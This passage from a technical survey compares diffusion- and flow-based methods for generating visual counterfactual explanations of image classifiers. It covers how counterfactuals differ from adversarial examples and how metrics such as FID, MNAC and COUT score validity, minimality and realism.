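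A region chosen at the start can also become wrong as the picture changes. A growing smile, for instance, moves the cheeks as well as the mouth. Guo and colleagues' MaskDiME therefore picks a new region at every step, from the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. It takes the top 5% of pixels for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks. It uses a wider mask for the noisy picture and a narrower one for the clean estimate that the classifier receives.

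Their ablation on smiles shows what each part adds:

| Version | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate, no mask | 95.76 | 55.2% |
| Gradient eight times stronger, no mask | 15.94 | 100% |
| Stronger gradient, fixed mask | 4.21 | 99.7% |
| Stronger gradient, new masks at each step | 0.71 | 100% |

The masks clearly help. The collapse in quality in the first row is harder to interpret, because FastDiME builds on the same one-step estimate and Weng and colleagues report no such collapse. Implementation details may account for part of the difference.

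MaskDiME uses the same diffusion model as DiME and needs no further training. Guo and colleagues report that it ran more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, and used about a tenth as much memory as ACE or RCSB.

### Changing the search itself

The methods described so far all gradually turn a noisy image into a clean one. As the noise is removed, edits become easier to confine to a region, but less of the image can still change. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by staying at one noise level. It mixes the photograph with 40% noise and then updates the same noisy image up to 15 times. After each update, a network predicts the clean image in one pass and the classifier scores it. The program stops when the probability of the target class reaches 0.85. Because the edit builds up over several updates, a region that has been editable stays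 editable.

The results depend on the noise level and on stopping early. On the larger CelebA-HQ face images, 20% noise allowed too little change, and only 87.3% of the edits flipped the label. With 80% noise, 99.9% flipped it, but FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6. Without early stopping, FID was 3.47.

FiRe edited 1,000 small faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME. But its clean-image network must be trained for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours on four GPUs for CelebA. If MaskDiME takes about 19 minutes per 1,000 faces with an existing diffusion model, FiRe saves enough time to offset its training only after roughly 95,000 edits. Training it for a single audit is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile, unless the better pictures justify the extra time.

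The same group's other method keeps the pretrained generator. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use latent flow matching, which gives an explicit direction $v$ in which the generator would move the code at each moment. The classifier supplies another direction, $u$, which may partly oppose it. CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ along the generator's direction and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it. When the two directions conflict, it weakens only the first part:

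$$\hat{u}=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5},\,0,\,1\right).$$

If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.5 and half of the opposing part remains. At −0.5 or below, none remains. LDCE's filter instead keeps or discards the whole gradient at each position.

On smile edits, keeping the entire opposing part gave an FID of 4.47. Removing it whenever the directions conflicted improved the FID to 3.66 but lowered the flip rate to 95.6%. CLEAR reached an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. It kept 83 to 89% of the opposing part on average, so a fairly light correction produced the improvement. CLEAR also pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region, which removes the autoencoder's reconstruction error there. It ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME at 256 by 256 pixels.

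Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ runs the one-step search inside Stable Diffusion 3 to edit faces at a high resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. One of these edits turned the eyes blue while making the hair blond, which revealed a correlation that FastDiME missed at lower resolution. To get a second explanation of the same image, the program blocks the regions that the first edit changed. The gradient comes from a smoothed copy of the target classifier, an idea from the earlier smooth counterfactual explorer. This copy must be trained once for each classifier, although the generator needs no training. Zeid and Bender give no running times, and they use their own scores instead of those most of the other papers share.

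C-VCE, from Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion network. During training, the layer learns to predict concepts such as "smiling" from the noisy code. To edit a picture, the user overwrites one of them, giving a new list $c'$, and the program exaggerates the effect of the change:

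$$\hat{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c')-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

The second prediction uses the concepts the network found in the picture. A separate classifier determines only where the edit may fall, which greatly reduces this gradient problem, but the generator then supplies the edit's content. C-VCE is therefore better for measuring how much a named concept changes the output than for finding what would flip the decision.

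On CelebA, Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a latent version of DVCE. C-VCE's edits stayed closer to the original pixels, and a face detector failed on 2.44% of them, compared with 3.84% for DVCE. Its flip rate was slightly lower, at 97.9% compared with 99.8%. A more telling test was adding beards to women, a combination that CelebA hardly contains. The DVCE version's edits changed the classifier's output as intended 74.8% of the time, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE's did so 1.3% of the time. Oueslati and colleagues present C-VCE's low rate as respect for the data, but it is a drawback for an audit because the investigator learns nothing about how the classifier treats a bearded woman. Parafita and Vitrià anticipated this kind of failure with their example of a woman with a moustache.

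### Editing without gradients

The gradient methods do not apply directly when an investigator can only submit images to the classifier and read its labels. TIME, from Jeanneret and colleagues' *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), needs only those labels. It groups images by the classifier's label and trains Stable Diffusion to associate a made-up word with each group. It then edits a photograph by swapping one word for the other in the prompt.

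In the benchmark results that Guo and colleagues collected, TIME flipped 97.1% of smile decisions on CelebA-HQ and 89.9% of age decisions. The age edits changed people so much that a face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of them to the original person, compared with at least 95% for the gradient methods. On street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should go on or slow down, TIME flipped 81.8% of decisions with an FID of 51.5, while ACE flipped 99.9% with an FID of 1.02.

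The made-up words also have a weakness that the scores don't show. A word learned from all the images labelled "old" picks up whatever those images have in common, including things the classifier ignores. This is the same confounding as in the bicycles and cars example, but here it affects the words used to guide the generator.

*V-CECE* (2025) instead starts from the concepts in the image and plans a short series of concept edits that should lead to the target class. A pretrained diffusion editor then makes these edits step by step. The method needs no training and no access to the classifier's internals. Because each edit is named, the result is easier to interpret than an image with many slight changes.

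### Scores on faces and on horses

The table compares most of these methods on two shared tasks: smile edits on CelebA-HQ, and edits between zebras and sorrels on ImageNet. For comparison, it includes DiVE, which searches a VAE's latent space, and STEEX, a GAN-based method from 2022. A dash means the papers report no score.

| Method | Generator | Smile FID | Smile flip rate | Zebra–sorrel FID | Zebra–sorrel flip rate |
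|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | VAE | 107.0 | – | – | – |
| STEEX | GAN | 21.9 | – | – | – |
| DiME | diffusion | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| DVCE | diffusion | – | – | 33.1 | 57.8% |
| ACE | diffusion | 3.21 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| FastDiME | diffusion | – | – | 96.5 | 14.0% |
| LDCE, text version | latent diffusion | 13.6 | – | 82.4 | 81.0% |
| TIME | latent diffusion | 10.98 | 97.1% | – | – |
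| RCSB | diffusion bridge | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | diffusion | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | latent flow | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |
| FiRe | one-step flow | 1.98 | 99.9% | – | – |

The methods now have nearly the same flip rates for smiles. Turning a zebra into a horse is much harder because it changes the whole animal, and DiME fails at it completely. Sobieski and colleagues ran the rival methods DiME, FastDiME and DVCE themselves, so settings that suit faces better than animals may have contributed to DiME's failure.

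The large differences in FID for smiles are partly an artefact of how the score is calculated. A method that leaves 95% of the pixels unchanged almost inevitably produces images that resemble the originals, which lowers its FID. A fairer version of the score compares edited images from one half of the photographs with the unedited other half. On this version, DiME scores 27.7 and CLEAR 17.4, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 8.

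### Choosing a generator

The choice of method depends first on access to the classifier. Any of the methods can be used if its gradients are available. If only its outputs are available, the options are TIME, V-CECE, Global Counterfactual Directions, Cao and colleagues' LeapFactual, or training a copy of the classifier and using the copy's gradients instead.

The choice of method also depends on the question being asked. A conditional VAE or a GAN such as StarGAN is still a sensible choice for averaging a named concept's effect over thousands of images, because each edit takes only one pass through the network. StyleGAN's separate controls are still among the best options for listing the attributes that a classifier relies on, although StylEx is slow to train. A diffusion or flow method with a mask is now the best choice for a convincing edit of a single photograph. Speed is less of a problem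 than it was, since FiRe takes about 0.4 seconds per small face image.

The older autoencoders do worse at higher resolution. When DiVE moved from faces of 128 by 128 pixels to 256 by 256, the share of its edited faces that a face-recognition network matched to the original person fell from 97.3% to 35.7%. STEEX, which uses a GAN, stayed at about 97%.

The need for training data is the hardest constraint to get round. Without such data, an investigator depends on a generator trained on broad data, such as the ones behind LDCE's text version and SCE-LITE-HQ. Schrodi and colleagues warn that these models may do badly on specialised images, such as biomedical ones, and that they carry social biases. An investigator with enough data can train a generator on the classifier's own domain, but that generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. Weng and colleagues raise this problem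 about their own method. When they trained a classifier to guide the removal of pacemakers from chest X-rays, they used only images of diseased patients, so that the edit would be less likely to remove signs of the disease too.

A different risk arises with a generator trained on broad data, which can draw a good rose from the word "rose" without any help from the classifier under study. The classifier will probably label the result "rose", and the edit will score well on validity and realism, but the petals may show only what the generator learned from captioned photographs. This risk is greatest for methods that use the class name to draw. LDCE is safer because it uses the name only to filter the classifier's gradient, but the filter can still hide a feature that the generator doesn't associate with the class.

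Schrodi and colleagues' test of DVCE is an easy way to check any guided method for this problem. The test is to repeat the edit with the target classifier's gradient switched off, or with a different classifier in its place. If the new picture looks the same as the old one, its content did not come from the target classifier.

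## Checking that the result is not an adversarial example

Switching off the target classifier's gradient reveals pictures whose content came from the generator. An edit can also fail when the change comes from the classifier but is too faint or scattered for a person to see, which makes the edited picture an adversarial example. The search finds such examples easily because the standard method for making a counterfactual, finding the nearest input that gets the desired output, is also a way to make adversarial examples.

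Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that when Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, researchers had been using equivalent calculations to fool networks since 2014.

The smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's decision is usually invisible. Suppose the classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the 49,152 numbers in a small colour picture, where each number lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If every number moves by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, in the direction that lowers the score, the logit falls by 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.004, or almost 2. This is enough to lower a probability of 0.87 to below 0.5. To get the same drop from a patch of 500 numbers, each would have to move by about 0.4. This change would be easy to see, but its straight-line distance from the original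 would be ten times as large, so a search that minimises this distance would find the invisible change instead. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly like weighted sums over short distances.

Counting how often counterfactuals flip the classifier's prediction does not show whether they are adversarial examples. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives the example of a handwritten digit that three methods altered until a classifier classified it as a 7. All three results are equally valid by that measure, but one was almost indistinguishable from the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one, made with the help of a generator, looked plausible.

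### What separates the two

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and recommend borrowing the attackers' optimisation methods, which already work on very large networks. They think adversarial perturbations explain little because the distance functions used to find them favour small changes to many variables, and because the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They also warn that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for images until researchers can better describe that space.

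Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples because the variables they change mean something to people. A loan applicant understands a change in income, but nobody learns much from a change in the redness of one pixel, although the search treats both as numbers. Sparsity and visibility don't explain the difference, they argue, because an attack that changes a single pixel is sparse and visible but explains nothing. Calling adversarial images impossible also seems odd, since some keep working after someone prints them and photographs the print. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining an image network requires finding meaning in its hidden layers. A generator offers another source of meaningful variables, such as those in StyleSpace.

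Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by the true label of the changed image, not by the purpose of the change. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. If a digit classifier never made a mistake, the smallest change that switched its prediction from "3" to "9" would produce a picture of a 9. Such a classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

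Freiesleben adds that adversarial examples and counterfactuals also differ, less importantly, in how close they must be to the original image. An attacker can use any image within some tolerance of the original, but a counterfactual has to be the nearest image that changes the classification, because a more distant one may include changes that didn't affect the result. For example, if a rejected loan applicant's counterfactual also had a different gender, gender would look like a cause of the rejection even if it played no part.

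The true label separates the definitions but does not identify the useful pictures. If an edit raises the cheekbones of an unsmiling face until the classifier labels it "smiling", the classifier is wrong. The picture is then adversarial under Freiesleben's definition if it is close enough to the original, but an auditor would still find it useful. Such pictures also raise Rodríguez and colleagues' count of non-trivial edits. Freiesleben recognises this overlap and expects the two fields to merge where the aim is to find bugs. Browne and Swift's criterion is more helpful for judging a particular picture.

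### When the methods give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when particular methods coincide. Near the input $x$, they treat the classifier's logit as linear, $f(x)=w^{T}x+b$. If Wachter and colleagues' method lands exactly on a target logit $s$, it changes the input by

$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^{2}}\;w.$$

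DeepFool, a standard attack, makes the same change when $s=0$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack also makes this change for one choice of its settings.

Using a generator does not distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method that searches a VAE's latent space with an attack that searches a GAN's. They proved that the two have the same objective if they use the same generator and encoder and are allowed to change every feature.

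Their experiments used simulated points in a plane and three tables of personal records, on income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then compared the rankings. On the bail records, with a neural network as the classifier, the rank correlation was 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool, and 1.00 between the two generator-based methods. Correlations between a method with a generator and one without were 0.65 to 0.71. Whether a method used a generator therefore affected the rankings more than whether its designers meant to explain or to attack. None of the data were images, so the experiments don't show how often a counterfactual image is adversarial.

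### Imperceptible changes as facts about the classifier

One could reply that an invisible edit is a good explanation because it changed the classifier's answer and so reveals something true about the classifier. Freiesleben describes a theory that supports this reply, in which Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to unlikely regions of the data, the near-linearity of networks, or the angle of the decision boundary, and Freiesleben treats what causes them as an open question.

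An adversarial edit does show a change that alters the classifier's output, and anyone worried about attacks would want to know about it. But a person looking at the picture can't say what changed, so they can't judge whether the classifier should have responded to it.

Edits that mix visible and invisible changes are more misleading. Suppose a search slightly darkens someone's hair and also adds a pattern too faint to notice, and the pattern alone changes the label from "blond" to "not blond". A viewer will see the darker hair and wrongly conclude that it changed the label.

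### Erratic responses to realistic images

A generator suppresses most invisible patterns because it has learned to draw images without them. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that this is not enough, because a classifier's output can also vary erratically among realistic images.

Suppose a generator darkens blond hair to black in 20 steps. The classifier's logit for "blond" stays near 2 for the first ten steps, except at step 4, where it dips to −0.1. A search that stops at the first flip returns the picture from step 4. That picture is realistic and close to the original, but a slightly lighter or darker shade would have left the label unchanged. It shows a quirk of the classifier at one shade and gives little evidence of how the classifier generally responds to hair colour.

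### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues' smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) is designed to ignore such dips. It uses distillation, which means training a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Averaging the classifier's gradient over the neighbourhood of each image would smooth out the dips, but it would take too much computation. The training includes blends of two images, adversarially altered images and softened labels, all of which discourage abrupt changes in the output. The second network also has activation functions chosen to make its gradients smoother.

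The search repeats four steps:

1. Move the picture a little towards the target class, filtering the gradient through a diffusion model as ACE does, but taking it from the smoothed copy.
2. Block changes that resemble those in earlier counterfactuals for the same photograph.
3. Restore the original pixels in regions that have barely changed.
4. Run the original classifier on the picture, and stop if its output has passed the required threshold.

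The copy only guides the search, so every finished counterfactual still has to flip the original classifier.

To find out whether a flip depends on a quirk of one network's weights, Bender and colleagues distil another copy from different random starting weights. They then measure the share of flips that carry over:

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{edits that flip both the classifier and the new copy}}{\text{edits that flip the classifier}}.$$

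NA stands for "non-adversarial rate". Multiplying it by the flip rate gives the share of all attempted edits that pass the test.

SCE was compared with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on six tasks. Each cell in the table gives the flip rate, then the share of those flips that carry over. ResNet-18 and ViT are two kinds of image network.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
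| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 99.0% / 98.0% | 100% / 91.0% | 100% / 78.0% | 81.0% / 92.6% |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0% / 80.4% | 92.0% / 64.1% | 75.0% / 52.3% | 91.0% / 97.8% |
| Smiling with copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0% / 55.9% | 88.5% / 12.4% | 57.5% / 14.8% | 94.0% / 100% |
| Smiling with copyright tag, ViT | 59.0% / 54.6% | 90.0% / 15.6% | 75.0% / 10.7% | 66.5% / 63.9% |
| Grey squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4% / 100% | 31.9% / 28.4% | 24.0% / 36.7% | 100% / 96.1% |
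| Tumour tissue, ResNet-18 | 56.5% / 29.2% | 93.0% / 44.6% | 77.5% / 60.0% | 53.0% / 100% |

The copyright-tag task shows how misleading a flip rate can be. Bender and colleagues added a small mark like a copyright tag to the corner of the face photographs, so that the mark correlated with smiling. On the ResNet-18, DiME flipped 88.5% of the decisions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over. So only 11% of its attempts passed the test, compared with 19% for ACE and 94% for SCE.

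On the plain smiling task, the differences were small and SCE had no advantage. ACE had higher flip and carry-over rates. Counting all attempts, SCE came last, with 75% passing compared with 97% for ACE. SCE's lead on the tag task was also much smaller with the ViT, where 43% of SCE's attempts passed compared with 32% of ACE's.

The grey-squares dataset has pictures of a square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but background brightness correlates with it, and the classifier learned to rely mainly on the background. SCE changed the background about as often as this reliance would suggest. ACE did so 37% as often, FastDiME 7%, and DiME never.

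Bender and colleagues also measured how much two counterfactuals for the same photograph differed, using one minus the cosine similarity of their changes. On the plain smiling task, SCE scored 72.9% and the next-best method, DiME, scored 42.4%. On the ResNet-18 tag task, SCE scored 30.9% and no other method reached 2%. SCE also concentrated its changes on a few attributes. On the plain smiling task it did so about as much as ACE (76.3% against 78.9%), and on the tag task it did so far more (72.5% against 29.3%).

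They then removed the parts of SCE one at a time on the grey squares:

| Version | Flip rate | Flips that carry over | Difference between two counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| No diffusion model | 48.5% | 41.4% | 74.8% |
| No smoothed copy | 2.0% | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| No restoring of unchanged regions | 100% | 93.6% | 6.5% |
| No blocking of earlier changes | 98.0% | 89.0% | 7.4% |

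When the search followed a smoothed copy of the classifier but didn't use the diffusion model, only about a fifth of the attempts produced a flip that carried over, so smoothing does not replace a generator. The diffusion model alone wasn't enough either, since the search hardly ever flipped the label without the smoothed copy. These pictures vary in only four ways, so the relative contributions of the diffusion model and the smoothing may be different for photographs.

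### Whether the test favours smoothed searches

SCE guides its search with one distilled copy of the classifier, and the test uses another. The copies have different starting weights, but Zeid and Bender, who reuse the test for SCE-LITE-HQ, state that they train both copies similarly. An edit that follows the gradient of one smoothed network will probably change another's prediction more easily, so the test may favor methods that make such edits.

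Zeid and Bender's experiment suggests that this advantage explains only part of the difference. They ran the search on the blond-hair task with different sources for the gradient. With the classifier's ordinary gradient, 44.4% of the flips carried over. Averaging the gradient over several noisy versions of the image, without a distilled model, raised this to 80.0%, and using the distilled copy raised it to 86.7%. Averaging alone gave most of the improvement. ACE's 98.0% on plain smiling also shows that a method can do well without distillation. The test may still favor smoothness itself, since averaging also smooths the gradient.

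*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grey-squares comparison with four random seeds. SCE still led, and on average 93.4% of its flips carried over. ACE's score fell from 100% to 58.4%. The earlier score was probably luck, since it came from flipping only 3.4% of the pictures.

The same paper gives reasons not to rank methods by this score. An edit can carry over without being meaningful, so a high score is necessary but not sufficient. On a blond-hair task, 95.4% of the flips from a plain diffusion autoencoder carried over, but retraining the classifier on its pictures removed only about 5% of the errors, with a spread of 14 points between runs. On the grey squares, only 32.7% of DiME's flips carried over, but retraining on its pictures removed 69.1% of the errors.

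A search guided by a smoothed copy of the classifier can also miss features that the original uses. Freiesleben warns that explanations from a substitute model may mislead if the substitute doesn't match the original closely enough. SCE avoids false flips by checking the original classifier, but if the original responds to a fine texture and smoothing has removed that response from the copy, the search will probably never change the texture.

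### Checks to run

The copy used in a transfer test should be trained on the target classifier's outputs, not on the correct labels. A classifier trained on correct labels and better data might not use the shortcut under investigation, so a counterfactual that accurately shows the shortcut would fail the test. Before using the copy, the investigator should confirm that it agrees with the original on unedited images, including those the original gets wrong. It is better to use several copies, at least one with a different architecture and no special smoothing, particularly if the search used a smoothed copy.

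An edit can pass this test and still be invisible to people. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, copies of the classifier can learn the same invisible patterns as the original. Attackers already rely on a similar overlap between models when they build an attack on a substitute model and use it against the real one.

A test that takes less work is to add a little random noise to the edited picture, run the classifier, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times to see how often the new label survives. The investigator should also test the unedited picture this way, because some classifiers handle noise badly whatever the picture shows. The edit should go well past the decision boundary before the test. If the noise typically shifts the logit by 0.5 in either direction, an edited picture with a logit of −0.1 will return to its old label about two times in five, even if the edit is meaningful, whereas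 one with a logit of −2 almost never will.

Finally, someone who doesn't know the classifier's outputs should compare the edited picture with the generator's unedited copy and describe what changed. If they see no difference, the picture may still be evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but it explains nothing to them. If they do, the investigator can reset every pixel that changed too little to notice and run the classifier again to test whether the visible change was enough to flip the label. In the example with the darkened hair, the label would return to "blond", so the visible darkening alone could not have flipped it.

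## Scoring validity, minimality and realism

Inspecting thousands of edited images one by one is impractical, so papers compare methods by scores averaged over a test set. A program that returned every photograph unchanged would have a flip rate of zero, but it would get perfect scores for pixel distance, preservation of the person's identity, number of attributes changed and the most common measure of realism. Adversarial examples score nearly as well on those four measures because they change the image very little.

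### Validity

The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes the score this way, but its formula counts any edit that changes the label. The results are the same with two classes, but with ten digits the formula would count an edit meant to turn a 3 into an 8 even if the classifier labelled the result a 5.

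An edit can flip a classifier's decision narrowly or decisively, so some papers also report how far the output moved. Weng and colleagues use the mean absolute difference between the classifier's confidence before and after the edit. Another score, BKL, is one minus the probability of the target class. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports similar flip rates for two versions of DiME, 97.9% for the full method and 97.3% for a version that stopped at the first flip. But the average target probability of the successful edits was 0.92 for the full method and only 0.65 for the early-stopping version.

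An invisible pattern can produce a very confident flip, so neither score replaces a check for adversarial examples, such as the transfer test on a distilled copy. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check: they blur each edited picture, which should destroy faint patterns, and measure validity again. On handwritten digits, validity fell from 100% to 61% for ExpGAN, a GAN-based method, and stayed at 99% for their own. The check is not reliable, though. They show three clothing edits from an early stage of their method and judge two of them adversarial, yet 99% of that stage's clothing edits had the intended label after blurring.

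The flip rate also affects the other scores, because many papers calculate them only on successful edits. A method that flips the easy images and fails on the rest looks better than it is. When Jeanneret and colleagues reran DiVE for their DiME paper, it flipped only 44.6% of smile decisions. Running its search for longer raised this to 92.0%, but FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8, and the share of faces that a recognition network matched to the original person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%.

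### Distance from the original

The simplest measures of minimality are the sum of the absolute pixel differences (the L1 distance) and the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). LPIPS compares network features instead of pixels. On all of these, an unchanged image gets the best possible score. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, REVISE had an L1 distance of 0.08, about half that of C3LT, a method that edits a generator's latent code. REVISE also had better LPIPS and FID scores, but it produced the intended label for only 2% of the digits, compared with 100% for C3LT.

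One response is to stop treating the smallest distance as the best. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses the score counterfactual latent divergence, which compares images by their latent codes. An edit scores well if it moves far enough from the original class, but not as far as other real images of the target class.

For faces, two scores measure whether the edited picture still shows the same person. Face verification accuracy (FVA) is the share of picture pairs whose features from a face-recognition network have a cosine similarity above 0.5. This threshold is too coarse for small edits. On CelebA smiles, Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME and ACE had almost the same FVA, 98.3% and 99.9%. They therefore proposed face similarity (FS), the average cosine similarity, which was 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for ACE. For other subjects, they use the same calculation with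 a general image network and call it S³.

Face similarity, like similar measures, can favour edits with visible artefacts. On smiles, ACE's edits scored 0.92 before the stage that removes these artefacts and 0.89 after it. The cleaning stage lowers the score because it changes more of the face.

### The COUT curve

Khorram and Fuxin introduced COUT in 2022 to measure how few of the changed pixels are needed for the flip. A program starts with the original photograph and pastes in the edited pixels in batches, beginning with those that changed most. After each batch, it records the classifier's probability for the target class and for the original class. Plotting these values gives two curves, and COUT is the area under the target curve minus the area under the other. It ranges from −1 to 1. With two classes it equals

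$$\mathrm{COUT}=2\bar{p}-1,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average target probability along the curve. If the first 10% of the pixels take the probability steadily from 0 to 1, $\bar{p}$ is 0.95 and COUT is 0.90. If the probability rises steadily over all the pixels, COUT is 0.

Weng and colleagues think FastDiME scores worse than ACE because it pushes harder towards the target class. Zeng and colleagues give nearly the opposite reason for FiRe's low score, that it stops early instead of maximising the shift in output. Both could be right. A stronger push can spread the change over more pixels, which delays the rise of the curve, while stopping early limits how high the curve gets. FiRe stops at a probability of 0.85, and an edit that ends there cannot score above 0.70 unless the probability was higher partway along the curve.

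A counterfactual image can get a high COUT score despite visible flaws and unnecessary changes. In Guo and colleagues' tests of MaskDiME, a version without masks got the highest score, 0.96, but its images had visible artefacts and changed 5.71 attributes per face. The full method scored 0.87 and changed 2.78 attributes per face.

### Counting changed attributes with an oracle

The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) measures how few concepts an edit changes. An oracle labels each face for CelebA's 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing lipstick, before and after the edit, and the score is the average number of labels that switch. An adversarial edit that switches none of these labels scores zero. An edit that faithfully reveals a shortcut scores worse than one that hides it, because the shortcut counts as an additional changed attribute.

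MNAC also depends on what the oracle has learned. The usual oracle is pretrained on VGGFace2, a large face-recognition dataset, but it learns attributes from CelebA, as the target classifier does. Suppose that 95% of the smiling faces in a balanced training set wear lipstick and only 5% of the others do. A network could then label 95% of the faces correctly by looking only at lipstick. If the classifier and the oracle both learn to do this, adding lipstick without moving the mouth flips both of their smile labels, and the edit counts as a successful smile. If the oracle has learned to predict lipstick from smiling, an edit that changes only the mouth may flip its lipstick label, and MNAC then counts lipstick as changed when it was not.

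Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two other scores that use oracles. The oracle score is the share of edits for which the target classifier and the oracle choose the same class. The Label Variation Score measures how much an oracle's output for each attribute changes, so it also picks up changes too small to switch a label. Both rely on the assumption that an adversarial pattern made for one network won't work on another. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes might, and that the oracle score may then reflect the oracle more than the classifier.

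The DiME paper proposed correlation difference (CD) because real attributes are correlated and MNAC penalises edits that show this. For an edit aimed at attribute $q$, let $\delta_a$ be the change in the oracle's label for attribute $a$, which is −1, 0 or 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_a \bigl|c_{qa}-c^{M}_{qa}\bigr|,$$

where $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the two attributes' labels in the dataset, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ over the successful edits. A low score means that attributes change together about as often as they occur together. On this measure DiME barely beat DiVE, 2.30 to 2.36, although it had a clear lead on MNAC, 3.72 to 4.63.

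Correlation difference (CD) compares the edits with the dataset, not with the classifier. If smiling and lipstick are correlated in the photographs but the classifier doesn't use lipstick, a method can improve its score by adding lipstick whenever it adds a smile. CD also relies on the oracle's labels, so it can't distinguish attributes that changed together in the image from attributes that the oracle was trained to predict together.

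### Realism

The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, passes the original and edited images through a pretrained network and compares the features of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\bigr).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the edited pictures are the originals with a little noise, both differences are close to zero, whether or not the noise looks natural. FID also doesn't depend on which edit belongs to which photograph, so, as Hvilshøj and colleagues point out, a generator could replace every face with an unrelated realistic one and still score well.

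sFID, the split-sample version of FID, compares the edits with photographs of other people, and Jeanneret and colleagues average it over ten splits. Using sFID instead of FID can change how methods rank. For age edits on CelebA-HQ, one version of ACE had a better (lower) FID than DiME, 16.4 against 18.7, but a slightly worse sFID, 28.2 against 27.8.

sFID compares two sets of images that show different people, so unlike FID, it wouldn't be zero for unedited photographs. Its value for unedited photographs would be a useful baseline, but the main comparison tables don't include it. On CelebA-HQ smiles, FiRe, CLEAR and MaskDiME all score between 17.4 and 18.1, and without the baseline readers can't tell how much these scores could still improve.

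The number of images also matters, because FID is biased upwards in small samples. Jeanneret and colleagues report an FID of 3.17 for DiME on the main smile test but about 50 on a small validation subset. When comparing variants on that subset, they used the same number of successful edits for each.

FID scores a whole set of images, but Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, introduced two scores for a single counterfactual. They wanted the counterfactual to resemble the target class, not just the data in general. In their example, adding bedrooms but no floor space raises a house's predicted price above £500,000. The edited house is fairly close to the data as a whole, but it doesn't resemble the other houses above that price.

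Both scores use autoencoders, which copy images of the kind they were trained on better than other images. For an edit $x'$ from class $p$ to class $q$,

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_q(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'-AE_p(x')\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_q(x')-AE(x')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}.$$

$AE_q$ and $AE_p$ are each trained on one class, $AE$ is trained on all classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means the target class's autoencoder reconstructs the edit better than the original class's does. A low IM2 means the target class's autoencoder and $AE$ produce similar reconstructions.

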